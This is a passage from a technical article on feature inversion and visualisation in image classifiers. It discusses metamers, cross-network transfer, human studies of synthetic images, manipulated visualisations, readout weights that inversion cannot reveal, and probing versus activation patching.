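Feather and colleagues then ran the search on AlexNet with an added smoothness penalty and a limit on pixel values, much like those of Mahendran and Vedaldi. People recognised more of the images than before, but still far fewer than natural photographs. Feather and colleagues argue that the priors used in many visualisations hide how much the network's criteria for similarity differ from people's.

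Changing the network made metamers more recognisable than adding the penalty did. In adversarial training, researchers repeatedly make small changes to the training images, chosen to mislead the network, and train it to classify the altered images correctly. Metamers of networks trained this way were much easier to recognise, although those from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. A recognisable reconstruction can therefore be evidence about the network, but only if the researcher knows how much the prior contributed.

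Using a prior to restrict inversion to natural-looking images is reasonable when the question is which photographs a network treats alike. Networks rarely have to process images that look like noise, and Ulyanov and colleagues point out that training does not specify how a network should behave on them. They see the restriction as a way to get more meaningful pictures. But a researcher who uses such a prior has decided in advance that the image will look natural, so its natural appearance cannot show that the network represents objects as people do.

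### How specific the images are to one network

If a reconstruction showed something peculiar to one network, other networks might not respond to it the same way. Feather and colleagues tested this by giving each network's metamers to all the other networks. The others generally did not recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet50. Across 219 layers from many networks, people tended to recognise the same metamers as other networks did. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some differences between images that people and other networks respond to.

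*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that metamers from the late layers of single networks are unrecognisable. But matching the features of several convolutional networks at once can produce natural-looking, recognisable images even for late layers, because it rules out many images that match in only one network. The resulting images are easier to interpret, but they show what the networks have in common and are less informative about any one of them.

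Images from FeatInv transfer very well between classifiers. Neukirch and colleagues reconstructed images from the features of three classifiers and had all three classify each set. The table shows the share of reconstructions whose most probable class matched the prediction for the original photograph.

| Features taken from | Classified by ResNet50 | Classified by ConvNeXt | Classified by SwinV2 |
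|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| ConvNeXt | 72% | 76% | 80% |
| SwinV2 | 77% | 79% | 81% |

Neukirch and colleagues take this as evidence that their results are robust. It does show that the reconstructions are not adversarial images that work only on the source network. But a classifier has hardly any advantage on images made from its own features. SwinV2 matched more often than ResNet50 on images made from ResNet50's features, and more often than ConvNeXt on images made from ConvNeXt's. ResNet50 did better on images made from SwinV2's features (77%) than on images made from its own (63%). The match rate depended more on which network supplied the features than on which one classified the images.

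The three networks may represent photographs in similar ways, or the diffusion model may turn different features into ordinary pictures of the right class, which any good classifier would recognise. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the transfer. When MiniSD generated images from class names alone, ResNet50 ranked the intended class among its five most probable for 89% of them, ConvNeXt for 92% and SwinV2 for 93%. The cross-network test gave similar figures, from 85% to 95%.

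Agreement on the class is also a coarse measure, because two networks could agree that a picture shows a toucan but respond quite differently to its colours and background. Comparing the features each network computes for the images, as well as the labels, would better test how specific the images are to one network. The contrast with metamers suggests a trade-off. A search without a prior finds images that are specific to one network but that people usually cannot interpret, while a strong generative prior gives interpretable images that are hard to link to one network.

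### Do synthetic images help people predict a network?

A visualisation with invented detail could still be useful if it helped people predict what a network would do. The main experiments on whether visualisations do this used activation maximisation and did not test feature inversion directly.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, studied channels of Inception-V1, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. They showed participants reference images for a channel, either synthetic images or ImageNet photographs, and asked which of two new photographs activated it strongly. One new photograph was among those that activated the channel most and the other among those that activated it least, which made the task as easy as possible.

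Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with natural ones. Guessing would give 50%, and they did little better than that with no references. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with natural references than with synthetic ones. When they saw only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% with synthetic images and 73% with natural ones. Participants who knew about convolutional networks did no better than others, and channels selected for their clear visualisations gave only slightly better results than random ones. Both experiments were small, with 10 and 23 participants, but the second replicated the main finding. Synthetic images therefore helped, but less than natural photographs found by searching a dataset.

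Defenders of synthetic images could argue that photographs show what occurs together with a feature, while an optimised image isolates what causes the activation. For example, dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs may not show which of the two a channel responds to. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel of Inception-V1 and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covering part of it. They placed one square to reduce the activation as much as possible and the other to reduce it as little as possible. Participants saw nine reference images and had to choose the copy that activated the channel more strongly.

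Each of the study's 323 crowdworkers saw only one kind of reference image. Two of the researchers also did the task under all conditions, to estimate how well a motivated expert could perform.

| Reference images | Crowdworkers correct | Experts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Natural | 67% | 73% |
| Five natural and four synthetic | 67% | 68% |
| Natural, blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |
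| None | 60% | 62% |

All four kinds of reference helped the crowdworkers a little, with no significant difference in scores between the four. Much of their accuracy required no knowledge of the channel. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would be right 63% of the time, as would always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied part of the picture. With the synthetic images, crowdworkers scored only about four percentage points higher than either rule.

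This task comes close to testing explanatory completeness as defined earlier, because participants must judge how an activation would change if the input changed. However, a square often covers more than the feature of interest, and some pairs of copies differed little in activation. Participants tended to do better when the difference was larger, so part of their difficulty came from the task itself. Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the earlier comparison online and again found natural images more helpful, so the use of crowdworkers does not by itself explain the different result when squares covered part of the image.

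### Manipulation, different processing and the limits of a maximum

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. Their method relies on the fact that images produced during activation maximisation look very different from photographs. They trained a small classifier to tell the two apart, which it did with 99.49% accuracy, and built it into Inception-V1. In simplified form, the activation A of a manipulated unit is

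$$A = \max(0,\, F - ks) + \max(0,\, D - k(1 - s))$$

where F is the unit's normal response, D is a response chosen by the manipulator, and k is a very large number. The classifier sets s to 0 for a photograph and to 1 for a synthetic image. For a photograph, the second term vanishes and A equals F. During visualisation, the first term vanishes and A equals D. Geirhos and colleagues used this circuit to make a visualisation show the Mona Lisa. In another test, they gave every unit in the last layer the visualisation of a different unit, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

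A second method needed no classifier. Optimised images usually produce much stronger activations than photographs, so the method added filters that become active only at those levels. All 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 then had almost identical visualisations, with no change in accuracy.

Even a network that nobody has tampered with can process synthetic images differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations for visualisations of Inception-V1's classes with those for photographs. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, photographs of crocodiles were about as similar to photographs of flowers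 or pizzas as to the synthetic crocodile.

Some units in ordinary ResNets were never active for any image in ImageNet's training set. They made up 2.3% to 4.4% of all units, although Inception-V1 had almost none. Visualisations of entire channels that were never active looked as meaningful as those of other channels. A convincing visualisation therefore does not prove that the network ever uses the pattern when it classifies photographs.

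Geirhos and colleagues proved limits on what anyone can infer from the inputs that give a unit's highest and lowest activation. For example, suppose the input is a single number x between 0 and 1. The functions x and x¹⁰ both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their visualisations would be identical. But at x = 0.8, the first equals 0.8 and the second about 0.11.

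Someone who knows only the minimum and maximum activation can guess the value halfway between them and be wrong by at most half the range. The theorems show that for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two extremes can guarantee a smaller error. No method can even guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether the activation for a new image is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Such guarantees exist only under strong assumptions, for example that the function is constant or is a straight line with a single input.

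The theorems are compatible with the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured. They rule out a guarantee for every possible network, but actual networks may be more regular than the worst case. The photographs in that experiment also came from the extremes of activation. Geirhos and colleagues found preliminary evidence that regularity matters. People understood a channel somewhat better when the first steps of the optimisation followed a straighter path (correlation 0.36).

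In a conference poster, Geirhos and colleagues recommend the method for exploration and for generating hypotheses, but not for confirming them. Later work has tried to improve the images. *VITAL* (2025) matches their statistics more closely to those of real images. In a study, 58 participants judged how well visualisations fitted a given word or a set of reference photographs, and described other visualisations in their own words. The descriptions of *VITAL*'s images fitted the intended content much better than descriptions of images from earlier methods, with a median similarity score more than 0.2 higher. This is good evidence that the images are easier to understand, but it does not answer Zimmermann and colleagues, because none of the three tasks required people to predict how an activation changes when part of the image changes.

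### Which of these results apply to inversion

The risk of manipulation depends on the inversion method. Optimisation passes synthetic images through the network at every step, so a circuit that detects such images could distort the resulting images. A decoder is trained on features that the network computes for real photographs. The circuit leaves these features almost unchanged, so it should have little effect on the decoder's images.

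The difference in processing also occurs with images made by optimisation. Feather and colleagues found that an image optimised to match a photograph's activations at one layer generally does not match them at earlier layers. The network can therefore compute the same features differently from the two images, so the optimised image may not show how the network computed them from the photograph. Shu's alternative, which uses the derivatives at the original photograph, is partly a response to this problem.

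The theorems do not apply directly, because they concern the highest and lowest values of a function, while inversion is a search for images with given features. An exact preimage has the same features as the photograph, so the network is certain to give both the same output. But real reconstructions match the photograph's features only approximately, so this certainty does not extend to them.

The percentages from the human studies do not apply to inversion either. Those studies compared synthetic images with photographs that activate the same channel, whereas the natural comparison for an inverted image is the original photograph. A similar experiment for inversion would show some people the photograph alone and others the photograph with its reconstruction, and ask both groups to predict how the network's decision would change if part of the photograph were covered. The reconstruction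 would help explain the decision only if the second group predicted better.

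## Why does a reconstruction leave the decision unexplained?

Even if every detail in a reconstructed image came from the features and none from the prior, the image would not show how the readout, g, turns those features into a decision.

The decision on a photograph x is g(Φ(x)), where g is the readout applied to the features Φ(x). Inversion uses only Φ and an image prior. If two networks share Φ but have different readouts, inversion returns the same image for both, given the same photograph and the same random noise if the method needs any. Yet the networks may have reached different decisions, or the same decision for different reasons. The image cannot show which reasons apply, so it cannot by itself explain either decision. Someone who also knew g could calculate the decision from the features, without the image.

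### One duck and three networks

Two networks, A and B, could have a layer with the same three features but compute their scores differently. For a photograph of a duck on a pond, the feature values are 2 for a duck-like shape, 1 for colour and 3 for a water background. Network A computes 3·shape − 5 and network B computes 2·background − 5, so both scores are 1. Both networks label a photograph "duck" when the score is above zero, so they agree on this one. Because their features are the same, inversion also gives the same picture of a duck on water for both.

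Removing the water from the photograph lowers the background feature to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Network A's score stays at 1, but network B's falls to −5, so B no longer labels the bird a duck. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the reconstruction. The reconstruction also shows the duck's colour, which has no effect on either score.

A third network makes things harder. Add a second background channel to the layer, also with the value 3 when there is water and 0 when there is none. Networks A and B give it no weight, but network C computes

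$$3\cdot\text{shape} + 2\cdot\text{background} - 2\cdot\text{second background} - 5 = 6 + 6 - 6 - 5 = 1$$

| Network | Original photograph | Water removed from the photograph | Only the first background channel set to 0 | Only the second background channel set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −5 | −5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | −5 | 7 |

In network C, the features contain information about the water and the readout gives it large weights, but the two contributions cancel as long as the channels change together. Someone who looked only at the size of the weights would wrongly expect the water to matter. The reconstruction is the same for all three networks, and would also be the same for a network that computed 3·colour − 5 = −2 and rejected the photograph.

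Every explanation leaves something out. Fan and colleagues point out that an interpretation that matched a network perfectly would simply be the network. But the reconstruction leaves out a single fact that would be enough to predict what network B does when the water disappears: the score depends only on the background.

### Trained networks that share their features

Networks with the same Φ and different readouts also exist in practice. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds in which the birds are pasted onto photographs of land or water. Only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. A ResNet-50 trained on them labelled 98.1% of test pictures correctly on average, but only 74.9% in the worst of the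 four combinations of bird and background.

Kirichenko and colleagues then kept every layer except the last and trained a new last layer on pictures in which all four combinations were equally common. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 92.9%, while the average fell to 94.2%. The features did not change, so inverting them would have given identical images for two networks that treated birds on unusual backgrounds very differently. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the problem was the weights given to the features. They also found that the logits for a picture were close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and for the background alone, so the additive scores in the duck example are close to this real case.

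The features limit what a new last layer can achieve. When an object's shape conflicts with its texture, an ordinary ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 decides by shape in 21.4% of cases. Fitting a new last layer to images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

The features the new readout relies on depend mainly on the data used to fit it. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that a new last layer brought no improvement when its training data had the same imbalance between groups as the original data, but sharply raised accuracy in the worst group when the data was better balanced. Inverting the features could not reveal which data was used, because Φ stays fixed when the last layer is retrained.

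The duck example is simplified. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) reports that a single value in the last hidden layer often mixes information about the object and the background, largely because the network averages each channel over all positions. A new last layer then has to keep both or lose both. Even someone who knows every weight in g will find the decision harder to explain, because a large weight on a mixed feature does not show whether the bird or the water raised the score.

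### Does training put the decision into the features?

Training adjusts Φ and g together, so details that help classification should be more likely to survive in the features. This is one reason to expect more from the images. Zeiler and Fergus argued similarly that because the network learns to discriminate between classes, its deconvnet reconstructions "implicitly show which parts of the input image are discriminative".

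Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, tested whether such pictures depend on the decision. They studied the deconvnet and guided backpropagation, a variant that also blocks the backward signal at units that were inactive for the photograph. Both can start from the logit of any class, so unlike inversion they pass through the readout. For a photograph of a tabby cat and a trained VGG-16, the saliency map changed greatly with the chosen class, but the pictures from the deconvnet and guided backpropagation hardly changed.

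Nie and colleagues explain this with a three-layer convolutional network whose weights are random. Each filter that responds to a patch of the image resembles that patch a little. If the backward signals can be positive or negative, these small resemblances cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation sets the negative signals to zero, so the resemblances add up to a copy of the patch, whichever class the calculation started from. With enough filters, the result approaches the original photograph. The deconvnet behaves almost the same way when the network has max pooling. Nie and colleagues conclude that both methods mainly recover the image and are in principle unrelated to the decision. A reader may therefore learn almost nothing about a decision from a clear picture, even one computed from a class score.

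Training still affects the reconstructed images, as comparing them with images from an untrained copy of the network can show. But a detail that training preserved may not have affected the network's decision on a particular photograph.

### Networks that can be inverted exactly

Some networks allow perfect reconstruction by design. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an image classifier that discards nothing before its final step. Each block splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

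$$a_{j+1} = S\,b_j, \qquad b_{j+1} = a_j + F(b_j)$$

Here F is a stack of convolutions and S only rearranges values, moving some from neighbouring positions into new channels. To run the block backwards, one undoes S to get b_j, computes F(b_j) again and subtracts it:

$$b_j = S^{-1} a_{j+1}, \qquad a_j = b_{j+1} - F(b_j)$$

A classifier can do well without discarding information along the way. In one invertible network, every layer holds 150,528 values, as many as the photograph. The function F within each layer need not be invertible, because running the network backwards only recomputes F. On ImageNet's validation set, the reconstructions had an average relative error of 3 × 10⁻⁶, close to rounding error. The network misclassified 26.7% of photographs, compared with 24.7% for a ResNet-50 of similar size, and a much larger version matched the ResNet-50.

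For such a network, inversion returns the original photograph whatever g is and whatever weights Φ has, so an untrained copy would give the same result. The network selects information only in the last step, where it averages each of its 3,072 channels over the grid and computes the 1,000 logits from these averages.

Ordinary networks are rarely invertible. *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) found that standard ResNets were not invertible after training on CIFAR-10's small images, and judged invertibility unlikely unless the designer adds constraints. So in most classifiers, reconstructions show some of what Φ has discarded. Making a reconstruction more accurate brings it closer to the original photograph, but does not help explain the readout.

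An explanation appears once the classifier's weights enter the calculation. Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks*, treat an invertible network as an exact transformation followed by a linear classifier. They find the nearest point in feature space at which two classes tie, and then run that point back through the network to get an image. If the difference between the two class scores is s, and w holds the weights that produce this difference, the nearest tie is at

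$$\varphi^* = \varphi - \frac{s}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

In the duck example, this lowers the shape feature from 2 to 1.67 for network A and the background feature from 3 to 2.5 for network B. Inverting the new points would give a slightly less duck-like bird for A and less water for B. The images differ because w comes from the readout. In Zhuang and colleagues' example, the left half of a handwritten 8 fades as the digit moves towards the boundary with 3.

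### Inverting every layer, or the logits

Inverting every layer in turn can show roughly where an ordinary network loses a detail, as it did when Rathjens and colleagues traced the objects that DETR missed. But in i-RevNet, every layer inverts to the original photograph, so the sequence of pictures is not a record of the computation.

The layers of i-RevNet gradually rearrange the information in an image so that a weighted sum can separate the classes. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon trained two simple classifiers on the features of successive blocks, using 100 of ImageNet's classes. The accuracy of both improved steadily with depth and rose most steeply over the last three layers. The reconstructed pictures would not show this change at any layer. The network also responds very unevenly to changes in the image. For a typical photograph, 1,000 of the roughly 150,000 independent directions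 of change account for 80% of the network's total response, measured by the squared singular values of its derivative. The exact inverse undoes this emphasis, so the reconstruction does not show it.

The other proposal is to invert the logits, the class scores that determine the decision. This is a stronger objection, because hardly any readout remains after the logits. All images with the same logits receive the same class, so the reconstruction is directly tied to the decision. But the reasons for the decision now lie inside Φ, and the question is whether an image that reproduces the scores can reveal them.

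*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that an image can have the same logits as a photograph without resembling it. The researchers built an invertible classifier with as many output values as input values. The first 1,000 outputs are the logits, and the rest have no effect on the class. They combined the logits of one photograph with the remaining outputs of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same logits as the first. The classifier was about as accurate as VGG-19, so poor accuracy does not explain the effect. A gradient search produced similar images for an ordinary ResNet-152, with logits that matched approximately. The appearance of an image reconstructed from logits therefore depends heavily on whatever supplies the missing information, usually the prior.

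A set of varied preimages reveals more than a single preimage does. In the duck example, every image that gives network A a score of 1 has a shape value of 2, with any background. Every image that gives network B a score of 1 has a background value of 3, with any shape. Someone who saw enough varied preimages could therefore tell the two networks apart. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) uses a related idea: it splits a trained network in two, as here, and uses invertible networks to recover the variations that don't change the first part's output.

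Even a complete set of preimages would not determine how the decision changes with the input. A network D that computes 6·shape − 11 scores 1 only when the shape value is 2, as A does, so the two networks have exactly the same preimages for that score. If a reed hides part of the duck and the shape value drops to 1.8, A scores 0.4 and D scores −0.2, so only A still labels the bird a duck.

### What a reconstruction can rule out

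Inversion can support a negative conclusion. If changing a photograph from x to x′ leaves the features exactly as they were, then

$$\Phi(x') = \Phi(x) \;\Rightarrow\; g(\Phi(x')) = g(\Phi(x))$$

and the decision stays the same. Information that is truly absent from a layer cannot affect the decision, provided that every path from the input to the output passes through that layer.

Many modern networks have skip connections, which carry values around a layer and add them back later. In i-RevNet, half of the values bypass each stack of convolutions F. A researcher who inverted only the output of F could find the water missing from the reconstruction, although information about it would still reach the readout by the other route. The inverted features have to include every value that the later layers receive from the earlier ones. In a vision transformer that classifies from a class token,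 for example, inverting only the last layer's patch tokens would leave out the token that determines the class.

The features must also be equal, and near equality may not be enough. If the water changed a feature by only 0.01 and the readout multiplied that feature by 600, the water would still contribute 6 to the score. A reconstruction would probably not show such a small change.

A decoder's failure also doesn't prove that information is absent. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard transformer language models, two different prompts almost never produce the same final hidden state. The researchers found no exceptions in about 5 billion comparisons. Their algorithm recovers a prompt one token at a time from a layer's hidden states, by testing candidates until one reproduces the recorded state. On 100 prompts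 given to GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token, while an earlier gradient-based method recovered none, although the information was there. The researchers leave open whether their result extends to vision transformers.

Even a perfect decoder can also fail to recover something that may affect the decision. Suppose a layer has a single feature, which is 1 when a bird faces left over water or right over land, and 0 otherwise. If birds face each way equally often on both backgrounds, no decoder can do better than chance at recovering the background from this feature. But replacing the water with land flips the feature for every bird and may change the decision. Editing the photograph and comparing the features directly is therefore safer, and needs no inversion. A reconstruction can suggest which edits to try, as the faded colours in DETR's reconstructions did.

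### Recoverability and use

Whether a reconstruction shows what a network represents depends on the definition of representation. Onoo and colleagues define it by recoverability. A set of features h represents a signal s if a chosen procedure π recovers s from it:

$$h \text{ represents } s \iff \pi(h) = s$$

They call π a readout, but the researcher chooses it, and it is not the network's own g. In their experiments, π is feature inversion.

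This definition is partly meant to make sense of errors. If someone mistakes a rope for a snake, the rope caused the brain activity, so under a purely causal theory the activity represents a rope. Onoo and colleagues can say that it represents a snake, because here π is the person's own report. This version of π is close to what the person does with the information, whereas feature inversion has no such link to behaviour.

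They also added noise to the features of VGG19 until the correlation with the original features was only about 0.3, and could still recover the photograph almost perfectly from the lower layers. This adds to the argument from Φ and g, because one picture can correspond to a large region of feature space, and the readout need not give the same class throughout that region. If noise lowered the shape value in the duck example from 2 to 1.6 and inversion still returned the same picture, network A would score −0.2 and reject the duck, so the picture and the readout together would not determine the decision.

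Other accounts concern what later computation does with the information. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish between information that a state carries, information that is useful for a task, information in a usable format, and information that is used. A rat in a maze may have detailed information about the texture of the walls, which could help it climb out but not find food. The retina's signals contain the identity of an object, but in a form that needs much more processing. Even useful information in a convenient format can have no effect on behaviour, and researchers have measured several such cases in trained networks.

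Baker and colleagues do not rank these notions, because the notions serve different kinds of research. Recoverability is the right one for privacy, because an access code can be stolen from a model's image tokens even if the model never used it. For explaining a decision, recoverability is too permissive, since by that standard an untrained VGG-19 represents photographs better than a trained one. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) partly corrects for this by comparing each trained layer with a random layer that receives the same image patches, but the comparison does not test whether the network uses the information it has learned to keep.

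Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate finding that a layer contains some information from showing that the network uses it. To test for use, they recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation responds as expected. They add that a response shows only that a component matters, not what it does. When researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the birds recover. The sudden silencing also disrupts circuits further along, so its effect exaggerates what the region itself contributes.

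Network C presents the same problem. Setting its first background channel to 0 lowers the score from 1 to −5, so the channel matters. But the first channel offsets the second, so the drop does not show that C needs water to recognise a duck. A researcher would discover the offset only by changing both channels together.

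## What do experiments show about information that is present but not used?

The duck networks show that a layer can contain information that does not affect the decision, but not whether this happens in networks trained on real tasks. Testing this requires measuring, on the same network, both whether a trained reader can recover the information from a layer and whether changing it there changes the output. Several experiments have found that the two results can differ in either direction, so a reconstruction can show details that had little effect on the decision and omit details that affected it.

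### An apple's colour and the lower class scores

Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured the apple as part of a larger test on AlexNet. They passed the 1,000 class scores for each of the red, green and blue versions through their decoder three times, first with all the scores, then with all but the five largest set to zero, and finally with only the five largest set to zero.

The quality of the reconstructions depended mostly on the 995 smallest scores and little on the five largest, which include the one that determines the predicted class. Further photographs gave the same result. Dosovitskiy and Brox relate this to "dark knowledge", the idea that the small probabilities a classifier gives to the classes it rejects carry more information than the prediction itself. For instance, a red apple might slightly raise the scores of other things that are often red.

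These lower scores hardly affect the decision. Suppose that the largest score is 10 and the other 999 are all 0. The softmax then gives the top class a probability of 95.7%. Raising one of the other scores to 5 could be enough for a decoder to recover the apple's green colour, but it only lowers the top probability to 95.1%, and the label stays the same.

The apple's colour may also have influenced the winning score, even though the decoder recovered it mainly from the other scores. The test does not rule this out, and Dosovitskiy and Brox conclude from AlexNet's predictions for the three versions that colour can be very important for classification.

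The comparison is also uneven, because it compares five numbers with 995. Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained the decoder only on complete sets of scores, and a zero is an ordinary score rather than a marker for a missing one. They judged the results of this test by eye and did not report reconstruction errors for it.

Later work supports the main finding. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) used a stronger inversion method and recovered much more detail about individual photographs from the logits. It attributes the poor quality of earlier reconstructions to weak inversion methods rather than to a lack of information. It also finds that architecture and training procedure affect how much information the logits preserve, so the amount in AlexNet's scores may not be typical.

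*What do your logits know?* (2026) finds that the highest final-layer logits can often be used to predict things unrelated to the target, such as the number or colour of objects in the background. The top two logits contained little of this information, but a fairly modest number of the highest logits was enough to recover it.

### Counting objects with a vision transformer

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, made both measurements on a network that counts objects. They took a 12-layer vision transformer trained on ImageNet and trained it further on synthetic images containing one to ten black shapes. Each shape was a square that filled one patch or a rectangle that filled three, so every patch was either completely black or empty. They made 100 images for each count and used three quarters of them for training. The network eventually counted correctly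 on every training and test image.

To test what could be decoded, Huang and Chang trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of activations. Each probe was trained to predict the number of objects in the whole image from a single token: a random token from a patch containing an object, a random background token, or the class token, from which the network computes its answer. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

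To test what the network used, they applied activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. They ran the network on a source image s and a target image t, and replaced token i of the target at layer l with the corresponding token from the source:

$$h^{\,l}_{t,i} \leftarrow h^{\,l}_{s,i}$$

The remaining layers then processed the altered set of tokens. If the output moved towards the source image's count, the copied token had influenced the answer.

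Huang and Chang's main example used one image with a square and a rectangle, and another with only the square. They measured how patching changed the difference between the logits for "two" and "one".

| Token | Layers | Accuracy of the probe | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | early | low | Copying in the rectangle, or an empty patch in its place, changed the count |
| Object | middle | rising, but still weak | Copying only the square, present in both images, changed the count |
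| Object | final | above 90% | No change in the prediction |
| Class token | middle | above 90% | No change in the prediction |
| Class token | final | high | The prediction changed to the source image's count |

The most surprising result came from copying the square's token in the middle layers. Both images had a square in the same place, so copying its token did not add or remove an object. Yet copying it from the two-object image into the one-object image changed the network's answer from one to two, and copying it the other way changed the answer from two to one. By the middle layers, the square's token must have contained some information about the rest of the image, although the probe could not read the exact count from it.

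Tests with more objects suggest that this information was imprecise. Huang and Chang took an image with a rectangle and three squares, and a second image with only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's token from the first image to the second in the seventh to ninth layers raised the answer from one to two, but copying it from the tenth layer onwards had no effect. Copying one of the squares as well raised the answer to three in the seventh and eighth layers. The answer never reached four, even when they copied the rectangle and two squares.

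Huang and Chang suggest that attention in the middle layers passes new information from the object tokens to the class token. By the final layers, a probe can read the count from the object tokens, but attention no longer passes it to the class token. They describe this account as preliminary.

The design of the network explains part of the result for the final layers. In a standard vision transformer, nothing after the last layer uses the patch tokens, so changing them there cannot affect the answer. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, confirmed this on a different vision transformer, where editing the patch tokens at the last layer did not change the output at all for any of the 1,024 photographs. The results from the tenth and eleventh layers of the counting network are more informative, because later attention could still have used the object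 tokens from those layers.

The lack of an effect in the middle layers also doesn't prove that the network never uses the count in the class token. When Huang and Chang replaced that token, the patch tokens still came from the target image, so later layers could have restored the original count from them. Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem in experiments that remove attention heads, the units that compute attention within a layer. Later components can partly compensate for the missing heads, by an amount that varies between inputs.

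The probes' low accuracy in the middle layers is limited evidence that the tokens there lacked information about the count, because the probes were linear, received a single token and had to name the exact count. Patching changed the prediction, so the tokens must have differed between the two images in a way that mattered for counting, and a more powerful probe might have recovered more from them.

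Huang and Chang patched 20 pairs of images and say the patterns were general, but they do not report how often the prediction changed. All the experiments used one trained network and very simple images.

Similar mismatches have appeared in other kinds of model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) divides a model's activations into features and compares those used by both a probe and the model with those used only by the probe. Removing the shared features changed the model's output substantially more often than removing an equal number of probe-only or random features. Many features that a probe relies on may therefore have little effect on the model's behaviour.

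*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examines two models that handle both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, probes worked well across a wide range of early layers, but interventions along the same direction had their largest effect at layer 5. In the part of BAGEL that interprets its input, the information was decodable only in some layers, and intervening along a single direction had no effect. Probe accuracy therefore did not predict where, or whether, an intervention would work.

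### When contributions from the background cancel

Information can also have a small effect because different parts of the network use it in opposite ways, as in network C of the duck example. The inversions in Shu's earlier *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) suggested this. Pictures from single channels retained much of the scene, but combining the channels using the weights for a class gave a picture concentrated on the foreground. In his later study, Shu tested the idea by changing images and measuring the network's output rather than relying on reconstructed pictures.

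In one of his examples, the units that cancel the background also carry the foreground. Let b be the strength of the background and f that of the foreground. Two units store mixtures of them:

$$h_1 = 10b + f, \qquad h_2 = -b + f$$

The readout computes

$$\tfrac{1}{11}h_1 + \tfrac{10}{11}h_2 = f$$

The background contributes 10b/11 through the first unit and −10b/11 through the second, so it has no effect on the output. It is still easy to recover from the two units, because h₁ − h₂ = 11b. A reconstruction from this layer could show the background perfectly.

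To measure cancellation in a trained network, Shu changes part of an image and calculates how much each channel contributes to the resulting change in a class score. The contribution t_k is the change in channel k multiplied by the sensitivity of the score to that channel. The interference ratio compares the square of the total with the sum of the individual squares:

$$R = \frac{\left(\sum_k t_k\right)^2}{\sum_k t_k^2}$$

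If two channels contribute 3 and −2, the total is 1 and R is 1/13, or about 0.08. If they contribute 3 and 2, R is 25/13, or about 1.92. These values average 1, the expected value of R if the signs were random. An R below 1 therefore indicates cancellation, and an R above 1 indicates reinforcement. For network C, the contributions of 6 and −6 give an R of 0.

Before measuring cancellation, Shu checked that information about the background was present throughout a layer. He blended natural textures into the backgrounds of 1,024 bird photographs at 5% strength, without changing any pixel of the bird. He divided a layer's channels into four blocks and estimated the network's response to the edit twice, once from a single block and once from the other three. The two estimates were much more similar for the same photograph than for different photographs with the same texture edit. In a ResNet-18,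 the difference in cosine similarity was between 0.56 and 0.60, so each block must have carried information about how the network responded to the edit in that particular photograph.

Shu measured cancellation between channels in another ResNet-18, which recognises cat and dog breeds. He altered the background of each of 444 photographs in four ways, using material from other photographs, and did the same for the foreground. He then divided the last layer's 512 channels into those with positive weights for the predicted class and those with negative weights. A background change that increases activations in both groups raises the score through the positive group and lowers it through the negative group.

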